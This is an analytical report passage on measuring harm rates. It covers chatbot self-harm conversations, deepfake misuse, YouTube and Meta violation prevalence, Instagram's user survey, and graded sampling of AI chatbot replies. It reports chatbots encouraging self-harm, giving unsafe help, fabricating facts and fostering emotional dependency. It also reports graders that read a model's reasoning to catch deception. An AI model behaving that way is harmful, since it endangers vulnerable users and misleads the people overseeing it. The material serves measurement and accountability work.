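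Clustering can raise or lower total harm, depending on how harm grows with repeated exposure. If the first view does most of the damage, clustering lowers the total because fewer people are exposed. If 20 posts encouraging self-harm do more than 20 times the damage of one, clustering raises it. Prevalence is the same whether or not exposures are clustered, so outsiders could tell the difference only if the platform published how many users had one exposure, how many had ten, and so on.

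OpenAI's figures hint that signs of suicidal thinking are concentrated in a small group of chatbot users. The company found such signs in 0.05% of messages, and explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent among 0.15% of weekly users. If every message had the same independent chance of showing signs, a user sending three messages a week would have a 0.15% chance of showing them, and one sending 20 would have a 1% chance. Regular users probably send more than three, so an even spread would probably have put the user figure above 0.15%. The evidence is weak, though, because only the message figure includes implicit signs.

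An average can also hide differences between groups. An injury rate of 3 per 1,000 hospital stays could mean a rate of 2 for nine-tenths of patients and 12 for the rest. For this reason, Santoro wants medical denominators broken down by race, gender, insurance status and clinical pathway.

### A denominator for conversations about self-harm

Mengesha and colleagues try to build a denominator from public data in their estimate of harmful chatbot conversations, introduced earlier. They first define the question by its subject, opportunity, risk event and timeframe, a format they call SORT. The subject is conversations between US users and chatbots. The opportunity is a user seeking support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The risk event is the chatbot encouraging self-harm or failing to discourage it, and the timeframe is a calendar year. Subject and opportunity together define the exposure,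 so the denominator excludes conversations on unrelated topics, such as recipes.

Next they grade the evidence for harm and for exposure in four tiers. Tier 1 is direct measurement by an authoritative source, such as official crash filings. At Tier 2 the analyst combines partial sources, and at Tier 3 experts give a plausible range. At Tier 4 the analyst abstains because the experts cannot agree or their range spans more than a factor of 100. The weaker of the two estimates limits confidence in the result.

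The last step is to compare two periods and assign one of four trajectories:

| | Harm per exposure rising | Harm per exposure falling |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure rising | Escalating | Mitigating |
| Exposure falling | Concentrating | Receding |

If the analyst cannot establish one of the trends, the question is "unclassifiable".

No source had counted the self-harm conversations directly, so the researchers worked at Tier 2. They started with ChatGPT's weekly users, who numbered 140 million in January 2024 and about 850 million in December 2025, and took the 18% who were in the United States. They then used ChatGPT's share of web traffic to scale this up to include rival chatbots, which gave 34 million weekly US users in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025. Multiplying by OpenAI's 0.15% gave about 4 million relevant conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.

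They then assumed that chatbots had handled 60% of these conversations badly until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October, following OpenAI's changes to its default model. That gave 2.4 million harmful conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. Harmful conversations grew by a factor of 1.7 while exposure tripled, so the rate fell to 1.7 ÷ 3, or about 0.56 of its former level. The paper prints this ratio upside down, as "3/1.7 = 0.55", but 3 ÷ 1.7 is about 1.8, which would mean the rate had risen. The paper's classification, "mitigating", is still correct for these inputs.

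To allow for error, the researchers assumed that each harm total could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction and each exposure total by a factor of 1.5. They drew random values from roughly those ranges and classified each draw. Their published weights are 58.6% for mitigating, 31.6% for unclassifiable and 9.8% for escalating. By the paper's formulas, about 82% of the draws come out as mitigating. The published weight is lower because the method moves weight to "unclassifiable" when the draws disagree about the direction of a trend, so the weights are not simple probabilities.

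The simulation also wrongly treats harm and exposure as separate estimates. Harm is exposure multiplied by the assumed share of bad answers, so errors in the number of users mostly cancel when one total is divided by the other. The rate falls from 60% to 33% only because the average includes the lower shares, 20% and 8%, assumed for the last five months of 2025. The finding that chatbots became safer therefore depends almost entirely on the three assumed shares.

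Yearly totals also hide changes within 2025. The paper's inputs imply that the United States had about 31,000 harmful conversations a week in January 2024 (34 million × 0.15% × 60%) and about 29,000 a week in December 2025 (243 million × 0.15% × 8%). Most of the 2025 total came before August, so the weekly count rose steeply and then fell back to about its starting level. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that a spike and reversal appears as a steady change under their method.

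### Hard tests as a stand-in for ordinary conversations

The assumed shares come from OpenAI's deliberately hard tests, which do not represent ordinary traffic, as the company repeated in the GPT-6 Astra card in September 2026. The company also counted any answer that did not fully comply with its desired behaviour. This category is broader than encouraging self-harm or failing to discourage it, so it probably inflates the estimate further.

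Dividing the 60% by 300 would be the wrong way to correct for this. GPT-5.4's harassment failure rate was more than 300 times as high on hard tests as in ordinary traffic, but much of that gap comes from the denominators. The hard test contains only risky prompts, while most ordinary messages give the model no occasion to harass anyone.

The right comparison is the share of risky messages in ordinary traffic that get a bad answer, which can be roughly estimated for a later model. Williams and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 gave unsafe help with self-harm or suicide in 3.7 of every 100,000 replies. OpenAI's 0.05% figure means about 50 of every 100,000 messages show signs of suicidal thinking. Dividing 3.7 by 50 gives about 7%, close to the 8% that Mengesha and colleagues assumed for late 2025. The match may be a coincidence, because the two figures differ in date and definition. It also doesn't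 support the 60% figure, which accounts for all the estimated harm in 2024 and most of it in 2025.

Mengesha and colleagues argue that a trend is more reliable than a level because stable errors cancel out. If hard tests overstated every model's failures by the same factor, the rate would still have fallen to 56% of its former level. But OpenAI's results differ on how much its models improved. The assumed shares imply an 87% drop in bad answers between GPT-4o, the older default model, and the GPT-5 update of October 2025. Clinicians who compared the two models' answers in difficult self-harm conversations found a 52% drop. If the clinicians were right, the rate fell by less than the paper estimates and the total rose by more.

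Errors cancel only if the measurement method stays the same, and OpenAI's has changed. The GPT-5.5 card, from April 2026, estimated 56 harassment violations per 100,000 turns. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), from July, estimated 8.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol and found no significant difference from GPT-5.5 in that category. Most of the apparent sixfold improvement therefore probably came from changes in the method, and OpenAI says the estimates in the two documents are not comparable.

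The direction of the self-harm trend is still credible for ChatGPT, since OpenAI reported fewer bad answers from the newer model in ordinary traffic as well as on hard tests. It is less certain for the market as a whole, because Mengesha and colleagues applied ChatGPT's figures to every rival while ChatGPT's share of users fell from around 80% to around 60%. Character.AI, a companion service popular with teenagers, grew from 28 million monthly users in 2024 to 45 million in 2025, and its rate of bad answers could have been very different from ChatGPT's.

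### Deepfakes and deliberate misuse

Nobody logs how many deepfakes people make, so Abraham and colleagues used a stand-in based on eight free deepfake programs on GitHub, a site where developers share code. They counted the stars, a kind of bookmark, that users had given the programs, and halved each star's weight every 24 months to allow for tools going out of date. They then fitted a statistical model to 296 deepfake incidents from 2017 to 2025, using the resulting index, the passage of time and Google searches for "deepfake" to predict the number of incidents each month.

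From February to September 2025, the database recorded 13.2 deepfake incidents a month, more than in any earlier period. Yet the researchers' risk score for those months was almost exactly average, down from well above average in the previous two years, when there were only 6.7 incidents a month. They attribute the fall to growth in the number of stars, their measure of tool availability, and say that incidents per unit of availability had returned to baseline. They leave open whether the risk had fallen or the star count had just grown faster than the incident count.

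The paper's own figures contradict the return to baseline. Its star index runs from 10 to 100, so it cannot have grown more than tenfold. Incidents rose more than fiftyfold, from about 0.2 a month before mid-2020 to 13.2. Incidents per unit of the index must therefore have risen at least fivefold. The score came out as average because it compares incidents with the model's prediction, which already follows an upward-bending curve over time.

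Stars would be a poor measure of exposure even with better statistics. A person can star a program and never run it, or run one copy to make thousands of videos. The index also omits commercial apps.

Deliberate misuse is hard to measure against any denominator. As Mengesha and colleagues point out, their method assumes that risk builds up through recorded use, but attackers do not disclose their activity and failed attacks go unreported. They tried the method on deepfake investment scams and found the question unclassifiable. Complaints to the FBI about investment fraud of all kinds rose from about 48,000 in 2024 to 73,000 in 2025. But research on consumer fraud suggests that only 4.8% of victims complain to a government agency or a Better Business Bureau, and nobody knows how many people the scammers approached.

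Using the number of attempts as the denominator would not solve the problem, because attackers decide how many to make. Suppose AI lets a gang make ten times as many scam calls, each half as likely to succeed. The gang would then have five times as many victims but half as many per call, so an analyst who divided by calls would conclude that AI had reduced the harm. AI does harm here by making attempts easier to make, and dividing by attempts removes that effect from the metric.

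Crime statistics usually avoid this by dividing by population. Mengesha and colleagues considered using the 249 million US adults who use the internet as a denominator. They call such denominators weak because they barely change and include people whom nobody targeted. But a stable denominator helps in judging whether deepfake fraud is a growing problem, because scammers cannot lower the number of victims per 100,000 residents by making more calls. That rate cannot show, however, whether each call has become more convincing.

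### When the rate falls and the total rises

"Mitigating" is an odd label for a year in which the estimated number of harmful conversations rose by 1.6 million. Mengesha and colleagues agree, and say readers should always read the label alongside the underlying estimates because a trajectory does not indicate scale.

The objection that a falling rate does not excuse a rising total is strongest as a claim about the company's responsibility. A company largely controls how fast it adds users, and it can foresee that tripling them at a constant failure rate will triple the injuries. The failure rate describes the product and leaves out the decision to expand. Mengesha and colleagues suggest that when growth in exposure drives the trend, limiting deployment or access may work better than changing the system further. The total also matters to other services, such as a crisis hotline deciding how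 many staff to hire.

However, a rising total does not show that people would be better off using the system less, because what they did instead could also cause harm. The relevant measure is net harm, which is the harm from AI minus the harm it prevents by replacing something worse. Suppose driverless taxis crash 5 times per million miles and human drivers crash 8 times. If the taxis take over 100 million more miles from human drivers, they cause 500 more crashes and prevent 800, a net reduction of 300.

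That calculation requires a crash rate for human drivers, and chatbots have no equivalent baseline. Without the chatbot, some users would have called a friend or a hotline, and others would have told nobody. Until someone measures how those users would have fared, a company cannot assume that its chatbot prevents more harm than it causes, however low its failure rate falls.

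## Violation prevalence on content platforms

Social media companies log every view, which gives them a denominator that most operators of AI systems lack. Meta and YouTube can therefore estimate how often people see content that breaks their rules without relying on user complaints. They have published these estimates for several years, long enough to show what makes prevalence rise and fall.

### From a log of views to a percentage

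Prevalence on a content platform is a simple fraction:

> prevalence = views of violating items ÷ views of all items

No company can review everything its users see, so it estimates prevalence from a sample. Software draws views at random from the log, reviewers decide whether the item shown in each view breaks the rules, and the company reports the share of sampled views that showed a violation. As Facebook explains, a post seen a million times is a million times more likely to be sampled than a post seen once.

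Suppose a site has 1,000 posts, 50 of which break the rules, and those 50 account for 1,000 of the site's 1 million views. Violations make up 5% of posts but only 0.1% of views. If one of the 50 then gains another 9,000 views, prevalence, measured as the share of views, rises to about 1%, although the number of rule-breaking posts is the same.

Platforms also publish the number of posts they remove, which is much harder to interpret. *Operationalizing content moderation “accuracy” in the Digital Services Act* (2023) points out that a rise in removals of hate speech could come from more hate speech, more moderation or a change of policy. Removal counts also leave out everything the moderators missed. Prevalence includes violating posts that Facebook caught too late, has not yet reviewed, wrongly left up after review or never detected.

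For this reason, Facebook (2021) called prevalence its most important metric and said it used the same metric internally. YouTube's equivalent is the violative view rate (VVR), which *Building greater transparency and accountability with the Violative View Rate* describes as the company's primary measure of its responsibility work.

### How many views to sample

If reviewers label 100,000 random views and find 100 violations, the estimate is 0.10%. Another 100,000 views would give a slightly different answer, and the standard error measures the typical size of that difference:

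> standard error = √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n) = √(0.001 × 0.999 ÷ 100,000) ≈ 0.0001, or 0.01%

Here p is the estimated prevalence and n is the number of sampled views. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the estimate, from about 0.08% to 0.12%. If the company drew many samples and calculated an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true prevalence.

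The precision of a prevalence estimate depends mainly on how many violations the sample contains. If 100,000 labelled views contain 100 violations, the margin of error is about a fifth of the estimate. Halving that margin would take 400 violations, and so 400,000 labelled views. For a harm that occurs in 1 view in 100,000, the original sample would contain one case on average, with a 37% chance of containing none.

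Stratified sampling reduces this cost. The company sorts views into groups, or strata, by how risky its software rates them. It then samples the riskier groups more heavily and corrects for this when calculating prevalence.

Suppose the software marks 1% of views as risky. Reviewers label 20,000 of these and find 1,600 violations, a rate of 8%. They also label 80,000 of the remaining views and find 16, a rate of 0.02%. Simply adding the two samples would give 1,616 violations in 100,000 views, or 1.6%, which is far too high because risky views make up a fifth of the sample and only a hundredth of the traffic. The correct estimate weights each rate by its group's share of all views:

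> prevalence = (0.01 × 8%) + (0.99 × 0.02%) ≈ 0.10%

The 95% interval is now about 0.09% to 0.11%, half as wide as before with the same number of labels. A simple random sample would need about 350,000 labels to produce an interval this narrow. Because reviewers still decide what counts as a violation, errors in the software's risk scores widen the interval but don't bias the estimate, as long as every view has some chance of selection.

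Pinterest uses a continuous version of this method every day. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company sets each item's chance of selection in proportion to its views multiplied by a risk score, then divides by that chance when it calculates prevalence. In three policy areas, the risk score raised the share of violations in the sample by a factor of 6 to 11. But relying on the score too heavily makes the estimate less precise. In a simulation, raising the score to the fourth power made the interval 2.9 times as wide as using it unchanged, because a violation with a low risk score then has a tiny chance of selection and gets a very large weight if it is selected.

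Dobi and colleagues found that prevalence correlated only weakly with confirmed user reports across Pinterest's policies, though they don't give the coefficient. The result is similar to the mismatch between the AI Incident Database and California's crash records. Many users don't report harm, and some who see forbidden content don't report it because they were looking for it.

### When reviewers make mistakes

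A confidence interval covers only the luck of the draw. It leaves out wrong labels, which matter a great deal when violations are rare. Suppose true prevalence is 0.1% and reviewers catch 90% of violations, but also wrongly label 0.1% of harmless views as violations. The measured figure is then:

> measured prevalence = (0.9 × 0.1%) + (0.001 × 99.9%) ≈ 0.19%

That is nearly double the true value, and about half of the supposed violations are false. Missed violations distort the figure much less, since missing a tenth of them lowers it by only a tenth.

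If the company knows both error rates, it can work backwards:

> true prevalence = (measured prevalence − false positive rate) ÷ (detection rate − false positive rate)

With the numbers above, this gives (0.19% − 0.1%) ÷ (90% − 0.1%), or 0.1%. Pinterest labels its samples with a language model and has people check a random subset to estimate the model's error rates. It normally publishes the uncorrected figure on its internal dashboards and applies the correction when false positives exceed about a tenth of the measured prevalence. Dobi and colleagues add that most false positives are borderline material, so an inflated figure may still reflect unpleasant content that users saw.

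YouTube checks its reviewers regularly but doesn't include their error rate when calculating its published intervals, according to Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines Enforcement FAQs*. If reviewers wrongly marked 1 in 2,000 harmless views as violations, that would add 0.05 percentage points to the VVR. The interval for the last quarter of 2024 was 0.08% to 0.09%, so an error of that size would account for more than half of the reported rate.

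### YouTube's rate since 2017

Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement* lists YouTube's rate as 0.63% to 0.72% in the last quarter of 2017 and 0.16% to 0.18% in the last quarter of 2020, a 75% drop between the midpoints. People often give the starting figure as 0.72%, which is the top of the 2017 range. YouTube attributes most of the drop to its investment in machine learning.

| Quarter | Violative view rate |
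|---|---|
| Q4 2017 | 0.63–0.72% |
| Q2 2018 | 0.26–0.32% |
| Q4 2018 | 0.23–0.27% |
| Q4 2020 | 0.16–0.18% |
| Q2 2021 | 0.19–0.21% |
| Q3 2021 | 0.09–0.11% |
| Q1 2024 | 0.12–0.13% |
| Q4 2024 | 0.08–0.09% |

The decline was uneven. About three-quarters of the fall between 2017 and 2020 had happened by the second quarter of 2018. The rate halved again in a single quarter of 2021 and has mostly stayed near 0.1% since. The figures before 2019 are less representative because each covers only the last 28 days of its quarter.

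YouTube's VVR excludes spam, and it excludes livestreams unless the creator later turns them into ordinary videos. An attack broadcast live would therefore not affect the rate while people were watching it.

The rules behind the rate also change. Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes* records that stricter rules on online gambling slightly raised the VVR in early 2025, because some videos people were already watching now counted as violations. Stricter rules push the rate up, so they can't explain its long fall, but relaxed rules or changes in method could have contributed. A fall as large as 87% between 2017 and 2024 probably means that forbidden videos get a much smaller share of views, although the exact improvement is uncertain.

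### Violent content on Facebook

Meta's figures for violent and graphic content are harder to interpret. They roughly tripled in 18 months, and the company gave a different explanation for almost every change.

| Quarter | Share of Facebook views | Cause Meta gave | Did exposure change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | | |
| Q1 2025 | About 0.09% | More sharing of violating content, and work to reduce enforcement mistakes | Yes, it rose |
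| Q2 2025 | Higher, with no figure in Meta's summary | Changes to reduce mistakes | Yes, it rose |
| Q3 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Largely reviewer training and review workflow | Unclear, since labelling changed |
| Q4 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to detection technology | Probably fell |
| Q2 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | "Real world events" | Probably rose |

The rises in the first half of 2025 were at least partly real. In January, Meta decided to reduce mistaken removals. According to its *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), it switched off error-prone automated systems, required more certainty before removing a post and relied more on user reports for less serious violations. These changes spare legitimate posts but leave more violating ones up, a tradeoff discussed in a later section. In its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025), Meta acknowledged a further rise and said it had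 taken extra measures to limit it, which suggests that the rise was not just a measurement artifact.

Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) attributes the third-quarter increase largely to changes in how reviewers labelled samples after Meta retrained them and changed their workflow. If the new labels are more accurate, the earlier figures were too low, and users had been seeing more violent content than Meta had reported. Nobody outside the company can tell how much of the jump from 0.09% to almost 0.20% came from the change in labelling and how much from the looser enforcement of the previous quarter.

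Meta could have solved this by having the retrained reviewers relabel an old sample. If they had found 0.15% in a sample that originally gave 0.09%, readers would know that the change in labelling added 0.06 percentage points. Pinterest periodically relabels past samples for this purpose.

The fall at the end of 2025 is more plausibly real, because Meta attributed it to better detection and didn't mention another labelling change for this category on Facebook. In the same quarter, however, Meta said reviewer training had caused an apparent rise in the prevalence of nudity on Instagram, from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%.

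Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) shows the latest increase but doesn't name the events responsible. The prevalence of violent content rose by 0.05 percentage points on both Facebook and Instagram. Footage of the same war or attack spreading on both platforms could explain this, but so could a shared change in measurement, because Meta had announced in March that AI tools would help measure prevalence starting with its next reports. World events are the more likely explanation because Meta reported little change in most other categories, though a new labelling tool could affect violent content more than the rest.

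Even a real rise in exposure doesn't necessarily mean an equal rise in harm. Footage of a bombing may distress one viewer and inform another, but both views count the same. The platform is also partly responsible for a rise with an outside cause, since it decides how widely its feeds distribute the footage. The figures suggest that people saw more violent content in early 2025, and probably again in 2026, but they don't support the claim that violent content on Facebook has tripled.

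### The platform writes the rules

A company can lower its measured prevalence of violations by deleting a rule. If Meta stopped banning a certain kind of insult, views of that insult would no longer count in the numerator, but the people insulted would be no better off. Even without manipulation, prevalence leaves out harms that the rules never covered.

Arturo Béjar made this argument inside Meta. He was an engineering director at Facebook from 2009 to 2015 and returned as a consultant on Instagram from 2019 to 2021. In October 2021 he emailed Mark Zuckerberg about a comment, "Get back to the kitchen," on his 16-year-old daughter's post about cars. The comment upset her but was far from breaking the rules. In the email, which appears in *Internal Instagram and Facebook Documents*, Béjar asked what would follow if policy covered only a single-digit percentage of what harmed people. His notes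 to the documents mention 2018 Facebook research in which users rated borderline content as just as harmful as content that broke the rules.

The best defence of prevalence is that a written rule gives reviewers something consistent to apply. Two people may disagree about whether a joke is cruel, and a platform can't remove everything that anyone dislikes. Prevalence is therefore a reasonable measure of how well a company enforces its own rules. To find out how many users have bad experiences, which prevalence measures poorly, the company has to ask them.

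### What Instagram's users reported

Béjar's team asked users about their experiences in a survey called the Bad Experiences and Encounters Framework (BEEF). Instagram (2024) describes its design in slides that became a court exhibit. The survey ran from 27 June to 8 July 2021 and went to a random sample of users. Each respondent answered five questions, chosen at random from 22, on subjects such as bullying, nudity and unwanted sexual advances. They could say that the experience had happened within the past week, longer ago, or never. Meta's researchers had included the "longer ago" option in an older survey because people who are asked only about the past week tend to report earlier experiences as well.

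The Record's *Meta whistleblower testimony adds fuel to push for online kids safety bill* gives the sample size as "238,00" users, evidently a misprint for 238,000. If respondents were equally likely to get each question, about 54,000 people answered each one, so sampling error was small in estimates for all users.

The best-known result is that 13% of users aged 13 to 15 had received unwanted sexual advances on Instagram in the previous seven days. Béjar's email to Zuckerberg gave a much higher figure, 24.4%. Béjar later explained that the higher number was unadjusted, because it covered only those teenagers who had reported at least one bad experience. The slides put that group at 54.1% of 13- to 15-year-olds, which roughly reproduces the adjusted figure:

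> 24.4% × 54.1% ≈ 13%

The email's other figures for this age group need the same correction. The share who were targets of bullying is about 12% rather than 21.8%, and the share who felt worse after comparing themselves with others is about 21% rather than 39.4%.

Another much-quoted figure is Béjar's statement to Zuckerberg that 51% of users had had "a bad or harmful experience" in the past week. The survey's 22 questions included seeing too many ads, having trouble posting a picture and the app crashing, so many of these experiences were annoying rather than harmful. But each person answered only five questions, and the share with at least one problem would have been higher if everyone had answered all 22.

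The age results are also less reliable because Instagram asked for age at the end of the survey and has it for only 67.5% of respondents. People who reported a problem had to answer a series of follow-up questions first, so they may have been more likely to quit before giving their age, which would make the rates for teenagers too low. People with a grievance may also have been more willing to take the survey, which would make the rates too high. Neither effect is likely to reduce 13% to a negligible rate, and according to Béjar's notes, Meta's older survey had produced similar results.

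#### Why the survey and prevalence differ

Respondents who had received unwanted advances said they came through direct messages 68.6% of the time. A measure based on views of public posts would miss these messages. It would also miss the social context, since a message that looks harmless to a reviewer may be the tenth unwanted message from the same stranger.

Much of the apparent gap is a difference in units, as the earlier conversion from views to people shows. In the same age group, 19% told Meta they had seen unwanted nudity or sexual images, according to Reuters' *Meta survey found 19% of young teen Instagram users saw unwanted nude* (2026). If 1 view in 9,500 contained such an image, a prevalence of about 0.01%, a teenager who views 2,000 items a week would have a 19% chance of seeing one that week. A tiny rate per view is therefore compatible with an alarming survey result.

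The survey also let Instagram test certain changes it had made to the app in the first half of 2021, because some respondents belonged to a "holdout" group that hadn't received them. Users who had received the changes were significantly less likely to say they had seen disturbing violent images, but more likely to worry about their data. A platform could publish results like these alongside prevalence to show whether users notice when violations fall.

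User reports are no substitute for measuring prevalence. Béjar estimated in the email that people reported only 1% of their bad experiences and that Instagram removed the content in 2% of those cases, or 2 removals per 10,000 bad experiences. Reporting on Instagram takes only a few taps, so the reporting rate is presumably far lower for an incident database that depends on journalists.

#### Meta's response

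When Béjar testified to the US Senate in 2023, a Meta spokesperson replied that such surveys were one part of Meta's safety work and had led to features like warnings before users post hurtful comments. The company also pointed to more than 30 tools for teenagers and their families. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, was more dismissive of the nudity result in a 2025 deposition, calling self-reported surveys "notoriously problematic". Claims Journal's *Meta Survey Found 19% of Young Teens on Instagram Report Unwanted Nude* (2026) reports that Meta's spokesperson dated the survey behind that result to 2021. It was probably BEEF, which asked about unwanted nudity in almost the same words.

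Mosseri has a point about self-reports, since people forget, exaggerate and interpret questions differently. But these problems affect estimates of how common an experience is more than comparisons between groups or over time, and Meta thought surveys reliable enough to guide its own products. It could have published the survey results with their limitations, as it does with prevalence.

The dispute reached a jury in August 2026, when four US states accused Meta of deliberately addicting children and hiding the harms. Béjar testified that safety was "an afterthought" in how Meta assessed and paid its product staff (Ortutay, *Instagram took 'don't ask, don't tell' approach to kids, former engineer testifies*, 2026). Meta rejected the states' claims. A week after the trial began, it agreed to pay $17 billion and add child-safety measures to settle with 47 states (PBS News, *Meta reaches $17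 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*, 2026), so the jury never decided whether Meta had misled the public.

### All violations count alike

A prevalence figure counts a view of a mild violation the same as a view of a severe one. Schultz gave the example of a naked photograph, which Facebook bans whether the person in it posted it or a former partner posted it for revenge. Facebook would give higher priority to removing the second, but each view of either one adds one to the number of violating views.

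Meta reduces the problem by reporting each kind of violation separately, so a drop in nudity can't hide a rise in terrorist propaganda. YouTube combines everything except spam in a single VVR, which would stay the same if views of illicit gambling videos fell by a million and views of videos promoting terrorism rose by as much. Separate categories don't account for differences in severity within a category. Those require severity weights, covered below.

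### What outside experts asked for

Soon after Facebook began publishing its metrics, it commissioned an outside review by the Data Transparency Advisory Group. The group's seven experts included its chairs, Tracey Meares and Tom Tyler of Yale. Princeton University (2019) announced the findings in May 2019. According to Plumb's *An Independent Report on How We Measure Content Moderation*, the group considered prevalence and Facebook's other metrics reasonable and in line with best practice.

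The reviewers assessed Facebook's method and did not certify its numbers. They had confidential details of how the company sampled and labelled content, but they judged its system for checking the accuracy of its own reviewers to be well designed "if executed as described". Plumb, who summarised their review, ran product policy research at Facebook, the company under review.

The group compared prevalence with crime statistics. Police forces try to establish how many people were victims, how many committed crimes and how many crimes went unreported, as well as how many they know about. The group found that prevalence lacked comparable figures, such as the number of users who saw a violation and the number of accounts that posted one. Its 15 recommendations included reporting figures for particular parts of the world. Facebook accepted some of the recommendations and said that a few weren't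 feasible.

Former platform employees made a similar case two years later. The Integrity Institute's *Metrics & Transparency* (2021) calls prevalence alone inadequate. It asks platforms to publish how many users saw harmful content over 7, 30 and 90 days, and how many had zero, one, two, three, four, or at least five exposures. It also suggests publishing the age and region of those who saw it, which would show whether a low average hid high exposure in a vulnerable group.

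Measuring prevalence for separate groups of users requires more labelling. If teenagers account for 5% of views, a random sample of 100,000 would include about 5,000 of their views. At a prevalence of 0.10%, reviewers would find about five violations among them, which is compatible with a true rate from 0.03% to 0.23%. To measure teenagers' exposure as precisely as everyone else's, the company would have to label another 95,000 of their views.

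Labelling enough content to break prevalence down by group was expensive when people labelled every item. Pinterest's language model has since cut the cost per label by about 95%, and Pinterest already breaks down its daily figures by country and by where in the app people saw the content. Meta and YouTube could probably afford to break theirs down by age. Children under 13 would still be hard to measure, because they have to lie about their age to get an account. Béjar testified that he had found tens of thousands of them on Instagram, and that the company had "no goals, no metrics" for detecting them.

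## Violation prevalence in AI model traffic

AI laboratories have begun to measure chatbots much as Meta and YouTube measure feeds, by sampling the service's output and labelling violations. The calculation is nearly the same, but labelling is harder because many important failures are far rarer than forbidden posts. Violent content made up about 0.2% of Facebook views in mid-2026, while GPT-5.4 gave unsafe help with self-harm in 0.0037% of replies.

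### One reply, one reader

Because a chatbot reply usually has one reader, a laboratory can sample replies instead of views. Labeling replies takes more work than labeling social media posts, because one label on a viral post can cover a million views, while nearly every chatbot reply is new text that needs its own label. Privacy is another reason not to have people read the conversations in bulk. Laboratories therefore rely on a grader, a second model with written instructions for spotting each kind of violation.

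For the ChatGPT rates quoted earlier, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5 Thinking grade only the last reply in each sampled conversation. To detect deception, the grader also read the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Without it, a grader would struggle to tell a lie from an honest mistake. For example, a reply counts as a "fabricated fact" only if the model's reasoning indicates that the claim isn't true.

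OpenAI's estimates for GPT-5.5 count violating replies before any other safeguard can stop them, so they include some that never reach the user. The company expects the rates in actual use to be lower. A platform's view log, by contrast, records only what people were shown.

A reply can follow the rules and still hurt someone, as can a post on Instagram. In *GPT 5.5*, a commentary on that model's safety document, thezvi complains that OpenAI's mental-health tests measure only whether the model broke policy, not whether the reply helped or harmed the user.

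### Users in distress and bad replies

In October 2025, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model and estimated how often three kinds of sensitive conversation occur. It reported the improvement as a percentage drop in replies that fell short of its guidelines, but did not give the absolute rate of such replies. Williams and colleagues later published an absolute rate for GPT-5.4 Thinking, a model that reasons before it answers.

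| | Weekly users showing signs | Messages showing signs | Drop in failing replies, October 2025 | Bad replies by GPT-5.4, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicidal planning or thoughts | 0.15% | 0.05% | 65% | 3.7 per 100,000 |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 65% | 5.2 per 100,000 |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | About 80% | 32.1 per 100,000 |

The columns for users and messages measure exposure. With roughly 800 million weekly users, 0.07% is about 560,000 people showing possible signs of psychosis or mania in a week. Some people show more than one kind of distress, so adding up the rows would count them more than once.

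We can't tell from the drop in failing replies how many of these people got a bad answer. Suppose each of the 560,000 received one reply that mattered. A 65% drop would leave 98,000 failures a week if half of those replies were failing before the update, but only about 2,000 if 1% were.

The size of the improvement also differs between test prompts and real traffic. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the share of disallowed mental-health replies to deliberately hard prompts fell by 90%, from 72.7% to 7.4%, compared with a 65% drop in real traffic. For self-harm intent, the drop was 47% on hard prompts and 65% in real traffic. The tests and the traffic figures use different standards, and the traffic figure for self-harm includes the effect of other safeguards introduced alongside the model. Still, someone who knew only the test scores would have overestimated the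 mental-health improvement in real traffic and underestimated the self-harm improvement.

Dividing bad replies by messages showing signs of trouble does not reliably measure how often a person in trouble gets a bad answer. For self-harm, this gave a plausible 7% in an earlier section. For emotional reliance, it gives 32.1 ÷ 30, or 107%, which would be impossible if both figures covered the same conversations. The result can exceed 100% because ChatGPT can encourage dependency in a user who has shown no sign of it, the two figures come from different models and dates, and some of the grader's flags may be false.

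### Why most flags for rare failures are false

Suppose 0.01% of replies are violations. A grader catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless replies. A sample of a million replies then looks like this:

| | Violations | Harmless replies | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the sample | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |
| Flagged by the grader | 90 | About 1,000 | About 1,090 |

The grader labels 99.9% of replies correctly, yet only about 8% of its flags are correct. Counting every flag as a violation gives a prevalence of 0.109%, eleven times the true figure. OpenAI compares the problem to screening for a rare disease, where even a very accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones. The company accepts some false flags because a stricter grader would miss too many real cases.

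The standard correction is the one Pinterest applies to its own labels, known in epidemiology as the Rogan–Gladen estimator. With the correct error rates, it recovers the true prevalence:

> (0.109% − 0.1%) ÷ (90% − 0.1%) ≈ 0.01%

But suppose the laboratory believes the false-flag rate is 0.11% when it is really 0.1%:

> (0.109% − 0.11%) ÷ (90% − 0.11%) ≈ −0.001%

An error of 0.01 percentage points was enough to produce a negative prevalence, which is impossible. Estimating the false-flag rate to within 0.01 percentage points, with 95% confidence, would take about 380,000 harmless replies with reliable labels. Even then, the remaining uncertainty would be as large as the prevalence itself.

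A remedy that takes less work is to have people check the flagged replies. Reviewers would find the 90 real violations among the 1,090 flagged replies, and dividing 90 by the 90% detection rate gives the correct total of 100. The laboratory still has to estimate the detection rate, because the ten missed violations are scattered among nearly a million unflagged replies.

Checking is only as reliable as the people doing it. When OpenAI had clinicians judge whether replies in sensitive conversations were acceptable, the clinicians agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time. Ordinary conversations are probably easier to judge than these serious cases. But if experts disagree on roughly a quarter of the replies in the category being measured, there is no agreed true prevalence for a grader to match.

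Some false flags have identifiable causes. OpenAI traced GPT-5.5's poor score on a hate-speech test to users asking it to translate hateful text, which OpenAI's policies allow. OpenAI also suspected that removing personal details from conversations made some of the model's statements look invented, inflating the measured rate of fabricated facts.

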